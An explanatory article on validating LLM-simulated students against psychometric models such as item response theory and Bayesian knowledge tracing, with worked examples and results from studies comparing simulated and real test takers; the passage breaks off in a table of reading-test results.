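# Testing LLM-simulated people against psychometric models of real populations

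## Simulated people and the models used to check them

A simulator is a large language model set up to answer as a particular person, or kind of person, would. Most simulated people so far are students. A researcher gives the model a persona prompt (an instruction to imitate, say, an average 4th-grade student) or trains it on records of what real students wrote, then gives it test questions or a tutor's remarks to respond to. Simulators appeal to researchers because a model can fill in a thousand answer sheets overnight, while trials with real students need consent and a willing school, take months, and may waste the students' time on material that turns out to be bad.

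The value of those answer sheets depends on how closely they match what real students would have written. Psychometrics, the statistics of mental measurement, already has models of how real students answer. Item response theory (IRT) describes how people of different abilities perform on questions of different difficulty. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) uses one student's answers to a series of exercises to estimate whether the student has learned the skill yet. Researchers can fit either model to real students' answers and then check whether simulated students' answers follow the same patterns.

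### What simulators are for

One use of simulated people is piloting test items, the individual questions on a test. A test publisher wants to know how hard a question is before it counts towards a grade, and usually finds out by trying it on several hundred students. A simulated class might replace that trial or make it smaller. The simulated students would only have to miss the same questions as real students, in the same proportions, at one point in time. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this simulating performance and distinguish it from simulating learning, where the student's state has to change from one exchange to the next.

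Simulated people must be able to change if they are used to evaluate a tutor or an assistant. To test a tutoring program, the developer runs it with simulated students and checks whether they know more at the end. Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners*, compare this to testing a car with crash dummies, since it can reveal a bad lesson before real students have to sit through it.

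Developers also use simulated students to train tutors through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out many responses and shifts towards the ones that earn a high score. In *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a chess tutor was scored on how a simulated player responded to its advice. Of the three uses, this one relies most on the simulator, because any quirk in the simulated student can end up in the tutor's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do next.

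Simulated learners predate language models, and rule-based and statistical versions go back decades. Koedinger and colleagues describe SimStudent, which learned algebra from worked examples and yes-or-no feedback. A learner who is shown that "subtract 5" is a good next step for 3x + 5 = 7, and who reads the example shallowly, may conclude that the rule is to subtract whatever number is there, and so subtract 2 when given 4x − 2 = 5. Beginners in algebra often make this mistake. SimStudent reproduced students' errors much better when it started with weak, general knowledge of the subject. When it started with strong prior knowledge, it almost never made the kinds of mistakes that students commonly make. This is a worrying precedent for language models, which start with a great deal of prior knowledge. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large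 Language Models*, cite a review of studies from 2010 to 2019, almost half of which offered no formal validation of their simulated learners.

### Sounding like a student

Language models made simulated people fluent, and much of the effort since has gone into making them sound convincing. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) describes a simulator for training a high-school tutoring system. Its developers summarised the style of real teenagers' chat logs and put the summaries into the prompt, wrote three learner profiles (motivated, mediocre and unmotivated), and added a randomised "inner monologue" to make the model less wordy. These techniques mainly affect manner and motivation, so a model can write like a bored fifteen-year-old and still solve every equation it is given.

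Yuan and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the competence paradox. Developers build language models with broad knowledge and the ability to correct their own errors, but a simulated student must understand only part of a subject and stay wrong about the rest. Asking a model to forget a method does not remove it, so the model's mistakes may be small departures from an expert's solution. A real student's mistake would follow from a misconception and recur on the next problem of the same type.

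In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured style and substance separately. They took online chats between middle-school students and human maths tutors and had models write the student's next message at each turn. When the real student had made an error, prompted models made the same error in about 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuned models, which had further training on real students' messages, did so in 5 to 8%. Fine-tuning improved the match in style much more than the match in errors. In one chat, a tutor invited a student to enter an answer, and the student typed "yes". A prompted model wrote a punctuated sentence announcing that it would enter D, while a fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you".

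The low scores for matching students' errors are partly due to the task. A student might make different mistakes on another day, and nobody knows what score a perfect simulator would get. But even when Scarlatos and colleagues included in the prompt a summary of how the student had behaved in the same conversation, the match rose only to 19%.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in chess. They prompted GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to play as particular people, and it chose the move the person had really played 23% of the time. After reading a tutor's advice it switched to the recommended move 72% of the time. It was a willing pupil, in other words, but a poor likeness. (The second score counts movement towards the move the tutor was steering to. Whether the real player would have taken the advice is a separate matter, and even a score of 100% would leave it open.)

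A simulator therefore has to answer to the record of what people did, and there are three things to ask about it:

- Are the simulated people as able as the real ones? They may be too able or not able enough on average, which is a level error, or differ from one another too little or too much, which is a spread error.
- When they get something wrong, do they get it wrong in the way real people do?
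- Do they learn at a human pace?

IRT can help check ability, and BKT and learning curves can help check the pace of learning. Neither IRT nor BKT in its standard form can be used to answer the question about errors, because both reduce every answer to right or wrong. A student who mistakenly subtracts 2 from both sides gets the same score as one who leaves the page blank.

### Item response theory

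The simplest IRT model bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each person one number, ability (θ), and each item one number, difficulty (b), and puts the two on a common scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7.

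Real items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate strong from weak students sharply, and others hardly do, perhaps because the wording is muddled. A second item property, discrimination (a), captures this: it sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Multiple-choice items also let people guess, so that even a very weak student has some chance c of being right. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning meets Assessment*, treat all these versions as special cases of one formula, which without its optional allowance for careless slips is:

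P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives back the Rasch model. Take an item with difficulty 0.5 and three students with abilities of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their chances of answering correctly are:

| Version of the item | θ = −0.5 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch (a = 1, c = 0) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Sharper discrimination (a = 2, c = 0) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
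| Four options, blind guessing (a = 1, c = 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Guessing helps the weakest student most, which narrows the differences between the three students. It also raises the chance of a correct answer above 50% for a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty.

The analyst estimates the abilities and item properties from a grid of people against items, filled with ones and zeros, by finding the values that make the grid most probable. This method requires a person's answers to be independent of one another once ability is taken into account, so that among people of equal ability, those who get item 3 right are no more or less likely to get item 4 right. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted chance unchanged, so analysts fix the scale's zero by convention, often at the average ability of the group that took the test.

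That convention can hide an error in the simulated students' average ability. If a simulated class is two units more able than the real one and the analyst sets its average to zero, every item will appear two units too easy, though the order of the items from easiest to hardest may still be correct. An error in the spread of ability affects estimates of discrimination, which describes how success changes with ability. If all the simulated students had the same ability, discrimination could not be estimated from their answers.

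The basic model assumes that ability, θ, stays constant during a test. This is reasonable for an exam but not for an hour with a tutor, which is meant to change θ. A teacher would distinguish between a student who gets the first two of four items wrong and the last two right and a student who does the reverse on the same items, but the Rasch model gives both the same ability estimate.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

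BKT keeps the order. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced it, and tutoring software has used it ever since to decide when a student can move on. It divides a subject into narrow skills, such as adding single-digit numbers, and treats each skill as a switch: the student has learned it or has not. Nobody can observe the switch directly. The software sees only right and wrong answers and keeps a running probability that the switch is on. Four numbers govern that probability for each skill:

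- initial knowledge (L₀), the chance that the student already has the skill before the first exercise;
- the learning rate (T), the chance that a student without the skill acquires it at any one practice opportunity;
- guess (G), the chance of a right answer without the skill;
- slip (S), the chance of a wrong answer despite having it.

Each answer sets off two calculations. The software first revises its estimate L in the light of the answer, using Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely that answer would be with the skill and without it:

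After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the exercise itself taught the student something:

Next L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

*StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version in which a student can also forget a skill. When the chance of forgetting is zero, as in the standard model, its equations reduce to these.

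*Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Noh, Chowdhary et al., 2026) starts from the default values of TutorShop, a platform for tutoring software: initial knowledge 0.25, learning rate 0.22, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1. A student who has the skill therefore answers correctly with probability 0.9, and a student who lacks it does so with probability 0.2. If the student gets the first exercise right, the estimated probability that they have the skill rises from 0.25 to (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.225 / 0.375 = 0.60. The learning step then adds 22% of the remaining 0.40, which gives 0.688. If the student gets the exercise wrong, the estimate falls to (0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.025 / 0.625 = 0.04, and the learning step raises it to 0.251.

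So a wrong answer leaves the estimate almost exactly where it began, because the allowance for learning offsets the drop. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, works out the level at which the estimate settles after an endless run of errors, and with these four values it is again 0.251. A student who fails twenty exercises in a row still has an estimated one-in-four chance of knowing the skill. Three correct answers in a row, however, raise the estimate above 0.95, the usual threshold for declaring a skill mastered. A simulated student who is too able will therefore clear most skills in three exercises, and a tutor under test will have little chance to show how it handles a student who is stuck.

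The two students with two right answers out of four now end at different values. The student whose answers were wrong, wrong, right, right ends at 0.93, while the one whose answers were right, right, wrong, wrong ends at 0.40.

To do this, BKT makes strong assumptions of its own. It treats a skill as either known or unknown, and the standard version uses the same four parameter values for every student. These values can also be hard to estimate. Van de Sande shows that when analysts fit the model to a class's average results, quite different combinations of guess and initial knowledge produce identical predictions. With the values above, 37.5% of the class should get the first exercise right. A class in which nobody has the skill at the start, but everyone guesses correctly 37.5% of the time, would have the same average as this one on every exercise. Analysts can distinguish the two classes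 from individual students' sequences of answers, but not from class averages. A simulated class could therefore match a real class's average results while misrepresenting which students knew the skill.

### Learning curves and the law of practice

Those averages form a learning curve, which plots the error rate against the number of practice opportunities. With the TutorShop values, the BKT curve starts at 62.5% errors, falls to 51% on the second exercise, 35% on the fourth and 16% on the tenth, and flattens out towards the slip rate of 10%. The curve is exponential because each exercise removes 22% of the remaining gap between the error rate and the slip rate.

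Psychologists long favoured another shape. The power law of practice, which began as a law about how much faster people get at a task, becomes the following when applied to errors, as in *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves*:

error rate = k × N^(−r)

Here N is the number of practice opportunities, k is the error rate at the first one and r is the rate of learning. If k is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the error rate falls to 30% by the fourth attempt and to 15% by the sixteenth. Each halving of the error rate takes four times as many total attempts, so returns diminish faster than on an exponential curve.

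*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how the power law of practice came to be called a law and then lost much of its support. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom compared power and exponential functions on 15 experiments, each averaged over its participants, and the power function fitted better every time. In 2000 Heathcote and colleagues fitted individual people in 17 data sets, and the exponential fitted most of them better. Averaging had produced much of the earlier result. Suppose two learners both start at 60% errors, and with each attempt one halves their errors while the other reduces them by a tenth. Their average error rate drops by 30% between the first attempt and the second, but by only 12% between the sixth and the seventh. The average improves more slowly even though each learner's relative rate of improvement stays constant, because by then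 the fast learner has almost no errors left to eliminate. Using response times, Evans and colleagues found that an exponential with a slow start fitted best in most tasks. Van de Sande notes that the question is still open for school subjects, citing a study of physics students in which a power law fitted even individuals better.

The shape of the average learning curve is therefore unreliable evidence when comparing a simulated class with a real one. A real class mixes fast and slow learners, so if the simulated students are nearly identical, their average curve may bend differently even when the typical student learns at the right speed.

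Dropout can also change the shape of a learning curve, and simulated students don't drop out unless someone programs them to. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that pupils in Chinese classrooms got a given pitch right 65.6% of the time on the first practice, 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Only 11.8% of the practice sequences ran to thirty attempts, so some of the late gain may come from which pupils kept going.

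One way round the averaging problem is to give every student a line of their own. The additive factors model does this on the log-odds scale that the Rasch model also uses. In its individualised form, for an exercise that needs a single skill, it reads:

log-odds of a correct answer = student's starting level + easiness of the skill + (learning rate × number of earlier opportunities)

The learning rate is made up of an overall average, an adjustment for the skill and an adjustment for the student. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali fitted this model to more than 15,000 users of MATHia, a maths tutoring program, across six topics. The students started at very different levels but improved at nearly the same pace. On the circumference and area of circles, the middle half of the students spanned 1.32 units in starting level. The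 average gain per practice opportunity was 0.45 units, and the middle half differed in that gain by only 0.07. A student at the bottom of the middle half therefore started about three practice opportunities behind one at the top, and the gap stayed about the same. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found the same pattern in general chemistry. Simpson and colleagues caution that the model is new and that some of its estimates were imprecise. If the regularity holds, simulated students should also start at widely different levels and improve at nearly the same pace, which is a demanding standard for a simulator.

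A fitted model of this kind can also simulate the student. Noh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated learners through each of their conditions without a language model, drawing right and wrong answers at random from an additive factors model fitted to logs of real tutoring sessions. Such learners have the right error rates more or less by construction, but Yang and colleagues point out that statistical models of students cannot take in a tutor's explanation. Deonovic and colleagues make a related criticism of IRT and BKT, that neither represents teaching. A statistical learner is often enough for a researcher choosing which problem to set next, but testing whether an explanation works requires a student that can respond to words, which is the reason to use a language model.

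### Three meanings of "calibration"

Work on simulators draws on several fields, and they use the word "calibration" for different things.

Item calibration means estimating the properties of test items, mainly their difficulty and discrimination, from people's answers. Calibrating a test with simulated students means estimating those properties from the simulated students' answers instead.

People who build simulators often use "calibrating" to mean adjusting the simulator until it behaves like a given human population. "Fitting" is a less ambiguous word for this. Yuan and colleagues use "calibrated" in this sense when they grade systems by how explicitly the designers specify what the simulated student knows. Their top grade, "calibrated or learned", goes to systems whose knowledge states, and the changes between them, come from human data.

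In statistics and machine learning, a forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers it rates as having a 70% chance of being correct should be correct. A simulator can be well calibrated in this sense and still be useless for the other two purposes. If a class gets 60% of its answers right overall, a program that gives every student a 60% chance on every question is perfectly calibrated, but it makes all the questions equally hard and all the students equally able.

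## Putting simulated and real people on one scale

An IRT model fitted only to a simulated class cannot show whether the class is too able, because the zero of its scale is usually the class's own average. Comparing the class with real students requires a scale that both groups share.

### Anchoring

Anchoring puts simulated and real people on one scale. The analyst fits the model to real people's answers, keeps the item difficulties from that fit, and uses them to estimate the simulated people's abilities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, using 536 middle-school students' answers to 15 problems on subtracting fractions. They fitted a Rasch model, rescaled the real students' abilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and applied the same rescaling to the simulated students' abilities. On this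 scale, a simulated class with a mean of 1.35 is, on average, 1.35 human standard deviations too able.

Fitting the two groups separately loses this information. Suppose the simulated students are 3 units too able. On an item of difficulty 2, an average real student, at ability 0, has a 12% chance of success, and an average simulated student, at ability 3, has a 73% chance. A separate fit sets the average simulated student's ability to 0, so it has to set the item's difficulty to −1 to match the 73% chance. The extra ability therefore shows up as item difficulties that are all 3 units too low, while both groups have an average ability of 0.

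Zhou and colleagues did the calculation both ways. When they asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with thinking mode on, for a typical student's answers, the anchored mean was 1.35 and the separately fitted difficulties were on average 5.96 units too low. The second figure is a poor measure of the level error because, when nearly every simulated student gets an item right, the data put almost no lower limit on that item's difficulty.

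Anchoring needs human answers to the same items, so it can test a simulator only on items that real people have already attempted.

### Measures of agreement

With both groups on one scale, the difference between the mean abilities gives the level error, and comparing the standard deviations gives the spread error. Researchers need to measure both. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) found that simulated answers to a questionnaire did not differ from real ones in central tendency on any subscale, but differed markedly in variability on all of them.

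The overlapping coefficient is the area that two distribution curves share, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves. It depends on both level and spread, so a low value can come from an error in either. Two bell curves of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart overlap by 0.62. If the means are equal but one curve is a quarter as wide as the other, the overlap is 0.42. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one model had almost exactly the right average ability and another was 1.35 too high, but both had far too little spread, and their overlaps with the real students were 0.40 and 0.36.

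The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two distributions, P and Q, by comparing each with the mixture M halfway between them:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over score bands. JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no band. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used JSD to compare the reading-test scores of simulated and real Norwegian pupils. They used raw scores instead of θ, so they gave each simulated pupil the same questions that one real pupil had answered. Otherwise, a higher score could have reflected easier questions rather than higher ability. Both JSD and the overlapping coefficient reach their worst value once two distributions no longer overlap, so neither measures how far apart such distributions are.

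For item difficulties, researchers mostly use four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulated and real difficulties put the items in the same order;
- Pearson's linear correlation, which is 1 if the simulated difficulties plotted against the real ones fall on a rising straight line;
- bias, the average of simulated minus real difficulty;
- root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference.

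The two correlations can be perfect when the difficulties are badly wrong. Take five items whose simulated difficulty is always 0.3 times the real difficulty, minus 3:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulated difficulty | −3.6 | −3.3 | −3.0 | −2.7 | −2.4 |
| Difference | −1.6 | −2.3 | −3.0 | −3.7 | −4.4 |

Both correlations are exactly 1, but the bias is −3 and the RMSE is 3.16. On the hardest item, a real student of average ability has a 12% chance of success, while the simulated difficulty implies 92%. Adding 3 to every simulated value would remove the bias but still leave an RMSE of 0.99, because only 9 of the 9.98 mean squared error comes from the shift. The other 0.98 comes from the bunching of the simulated difficulties.

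With real data, too, simulated and human results can correlate strongly but differ greatly in value. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had language models answer college algebra questions, and the difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those estimated from students' answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that the RMSE was 1.90, on items whose difficulties span only −2 to 2. (They describe Pearson's correlation as a measure of "absolute linear alignment", which is misleading because neither a shift nor a stretch affects it.) Outside testing, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two large comparisons of simulated and real social science experiments in which the effect sizes correlated at up to about 0.85, although the models overestimated them.

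A large bias is tolerable for a test developer who only wants to rank questions from easy to hard, but not for anyone setting a pass mark.

### The noise floor

Two groups of real students would also differ, so a simulator should not have to match real students more closely than they match each other. Balog and Bakken estimated this difference, which they call the noise floor, by dividing their 2,359 students into two halves of 40 classes each. They kept classes whole because classmates share a teacher, so splitting classes would have made the halves look more alike than independent samples. The halves differed by 2.6 percentage points in average score and had a JSD of 0.006. The share of students who got each question right correlated between the halves at 0.895 (Pearson) and 0.845 (Spearman).

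On this test, a simulator with a Pearson correlation of 0.88 would do about as well as another group of real pupils. A very large simulated class might do slightly better, up to about 0.95, because only the real pupils would contribute sampling error.

The noise floor depends on the sample, so researchers must calculate it for each data set. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) generated answers to 50 items from two groups of artificial students with the same distribution of ability. The item difficulties estimated from the two groups correlated at 0.954 on average with 200 students per group and 0.905 with 150.

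A simulator of particular individuals needs a different comparison, because people do not always repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of 1,000 people, built from long interviews, that reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Because this figure is relative to people's own consistency, the simulations matched less than 85% of the answers.

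A baseline without a language model also helps in interpreting the scores. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey as particular respondents, and scored the results on an index of similarity to the human data. The best model reached 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 people reached 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, reached 0.82 when fitted only to other respondents, slightly higher than the best language model.

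### Measurement invariance and person fit

An anchored ability means the same thing for both groups only if a real and a simulated student of equal ability have the same chance of answering any given item correctly. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance, and they call a violation of it differential item functioning. He-Yueya and colleagues give the example of a maths test taken by native English speakers and people still learning English. A wordy problem might be harder for the learners than for native speakers who are just as good at maths.

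He-Yueya and colleagues test for it by estimating the item difficulties separately in each group and correlating them. Separate fitting helps here because the shift that hides a level error doesn't change the correlation. In their trials with artificial students, the correlation was still 0.945 when one group was less able and less varied than the other. It fell to 0.814 when 10 of the 50 items functioned differently in the two groups, and to 0.372 when all 50 did. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the items function similarly in both groups, but it can't be used to check whether the simulated students are too able.

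Scores can match even when invariance fails completely. He-Yueya and colleagues took children's answers to maths questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, and shuffled each child's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every child kept the same total score, but the new item difficulties correlated with the original ones at only 0.07. Under the Rasch model, when everyone has answered the same items, the ability estimate depends only on the total score. The shuffled children would therefore match the real ones exactly in mean ability, standard deviation, overlapping coefficient and JSD. Balog and Bakken produced a milder version by randomly changing simulated pupils' correct answers to wrong ones until the average score was right. The correlation of item difficulties stayed near zero because the random errors did not depend on how hard each question was.

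Person fit concerns the pattern of a single respondent's answers. A common statistic for it is infit, which compares the surprises in the answers with the amount of surprise the model predicts:

infit = Σ(x − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the predicted chance of a right answer, and the sums run over the items. Suppose three students each get three of the five items above right. The Rasch model gives all three an ability of 0.59, but their infit differs widely:

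| Answers, from easiest item to hardest | Infit |
|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.43 |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 1.02 |
| wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 3.23 |

Values near 1 are typical of people who follow the model. The third student fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, which makes the ability estimate hard to interpret. The first student's answers are perfectly orderly, which is also suspicious, though less obviously. Real people sometimes miss easy questions and guess hard ones correctly, so a whole class of answer sheets like this one would be more predictable than a real class.

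Analysts can also calculate infit for an item, by summing over people. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) fixed the item properties at values estimated from a survey in which 6,245 Korean adults rated their own digital skills. They then had an OpenAI model answer the same 14 questions in the role of 1,300 invented people. The simulated answers had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the items, while human values across all 14 ran from 0.80 to 1.27. When Song and Hong fitted a separate model to the simulated answers, the low infit disappeared. The same regularity appeared instead as more widely spread item difficulties and thresholds (the points where one answer category gives way to the next), so an analyst without the human scale would have missed it.

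The two remaining items, both about scanning for malware, were not invariant. Song and Hong kept the human thresholds but re-estimated the difficulties from the simulated answers, a procedure they call partial anchoring. Relative to the other items, the malware items came out 1.8 units harder for the simulated people than for the real ones.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes a related check. The check treats a model's probabilities for the answer options as those of one imaginary test taker, of average ability for example, and compares them with the probabilities that human item curves predict for that ability.

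### Different learners, same learning curve

Learning over time brings a further complication, because very different learners can produce the same average curve. In BKT, as van de Sande derives, the share of a class that answers correctly after n earlier exercises is

share correct = 1 − S − A(1 − T)ⁿ, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

Guessing (G) and initial knowledge (L₀) appear only inside A, so more of one can make up exactly for less of the other. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, drew attention to the problem with three sets of parameters, all with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. The last two columns of this table, worked out from their parameters, show what happens to individual students:

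| Know the skill at the start | Guess rate | First answer right | Second answer right | Second right, if first was right | Second right, if first was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0% | 53% | 57% | 95% | 15% |
| 36% | 30% | 53% | 58% | 74% | 39% |
| 1% | 53% | 53% | 58% | 58% | 57% |

The average curves are the same apart from rounding in the parameters, though over half of the first class knows the skill at the start and almost nobody in the third does. A tutor would have good reason to treat the classes differently. For an average student to have a 95% chance of knowing the skill takes 21 exercises in the first class and 29 in the third. (Beck and Chang print 24 and 32, which do not follow from their parameters, but the gap is the same.)

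Researchers disagree about how serious this ambiguity is for BKT in general. Beck and Chang concluded that even large amounts of performance data are not enough to estimate the model, and that analysts must add prior beliefs about plausible values. Van de Sande replied that the ambiguity affects the averaged curve but disappears for individual sequences that contain both right and wrong answers. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) argued that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions, meaning that only one set of parameters fits, and that Beck and Chang had misnamed the problem.

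The last two columns of the table support the critics on the mathematics, since anyone with individual answer records could tell the three classes apart after two exercises. Results have been messier in practice. Beck and Chang also fitted BKT to records from 360 children using a reading tutor. Without prior beliefs, the fitted model implied that a child needed 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it, compared with 16 when prior beliefs were included. Doroudi and Brunskill accept that fits can go wrong in a different way, which they call semantic model degeneracy, where the best-fitting parameters contradict the model's assumptions. They show that this can happen when BKT is the wrong model of how the students learn. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, still list multiple viable sets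 of parameters among the problems of the usual fitting algorithm. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) cites evidence that learning-curve models can also give nearly identical predictions with different parameters.

Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by comparing the answer sequences directly, for example how often a right answer follows a wrong one in each group, which requires no estimate of hidden knowledge. If they want to compare learning parameters, the human data may give less reliable estimates than the simulated data. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports exact recovery of a learner model's parameters from practice data designed for the purpose, but not from observational records. Researchers can give simulated students any practice schedule, but real students' logs usually come from ordinary lessons.

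## Ability levels and spread of prompted simulators

Testing agencies keep records of how people answered old tests, so researchers can give a prompted model the same questions and compare scores without recruiting anyone. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 text-only multiple-choice questions, 249 in maths and 240 in reading. The questions came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government programme that tests schoolchildren in grades 4, 8 and 12.

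### Asking for an average student

Each model answered questions under four prompts. The first contained only the question. The second added an instruction to act as an average student of the grade, and the third also specified that the model's reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should suit that grade. The fourth had the model first consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, give the wrong answer such a student would most likely pick.

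Srivatsa and colleagues converted the results to percentile ranks on a Rasch scale, where 50 is the average student. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the plain prompt and the second from telling the model its grade.

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
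| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 63.7 → 57.8 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in every grade and both subjects. OpenAI's o3-Mini hardly responded to the grade in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, responded too strongly, and on grade 4 reading it fell to about the level of random guessing. The fourth prompt moved scores the most but did not always bring them closest to 50. Two models tuned for teaching did no better than general ones.

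Mistral-7B came closest, missing the average by 10 percentile points across the six tests. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in whose ability is within one unit of the average (the 16th to 84th percentiles), and Mistral-7B meets this criterion on all six. But much of its success as a simulated student comes from being weak at maths, since its maths ability was already near the average when the prompt didn't specify a grade.

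The percentile ranks look more exact than they are. A full Rasch fit needs individual students' answers, and Srivatsa and colleagues had only the percentage of students who chose each option. They derived each question's difficulty from the proportion who got it right, p:

b = ln((1 − p) / p)

This formula places a model that does as well as the national average at about the 50th percentile, as it should. Percentiles further from the middle are less certain because they depend on how widely students' abilities vary. Srivatsa and colleagues could not estimate that spread from percentages correct, so they assumed a standard deviation of 1.

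Suppose students get 60% of a set of equally hard questions right and a model gets 80%. The shortcut puts the model at the 84th percentile. Its true rank would be about the 97th percentile if the students' abilities had a standard deviation of 0.5, the 82nd if it were 1, and the 71st if it were 1.5. The shortcut is off even at a standard deviation of 1 because it treats the group's percentage as the average student's own chance of a correct answer. The finding that strong models are above average still holds, but a rank of 98 does not measure how far above. The design also cannot measure error in the spread of abilities, because it counts each model as a single test taker.

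Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 model versions to answer as a weak, an average or a strong student. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and both halves of the SAT, the US college admission test. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT maths questions right with no persona and 91.4% as a weak student.

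The weak-student prompt lowered accuracy in 47 of the 84 pairings of model and test, raised it in 35 and left it unchanged in two. These results barely support Li and colleagues' statement that the changes generally went in the expected direction. The largest drop was 5.5 points.

Both studies tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B. When Srivatsa and colleagues prompted the models to perform at an average level, their scores fell by as much as 59 and 93 percentile points, respectively. When Li and colleagues prompted them to perform at a weak level, neither lost more than about one percentage point of accuracy on any test, and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved on SAT maths. The studies used different tests and scales, but the wording of the prompts probably matters more. Li and colleagues specified little more than a proficiency level, whereas the most detailed prompt from Srivatsa and colleagues told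 the model to answer incorrectly whenever it predicted that a student would.

### When guessing beats GPT-5.4

Newer models' scores are no closer to those of real children. In a pilot study, Balog and Bakken asked six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, and told them in the prompt that the student might not always answer correctly. They compared the results with half of their 2,359 pupils, who got 68.7% of their answers right. A Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0 would mean identical score distributions.

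| | Answers correct | JSD from real pupils |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 |
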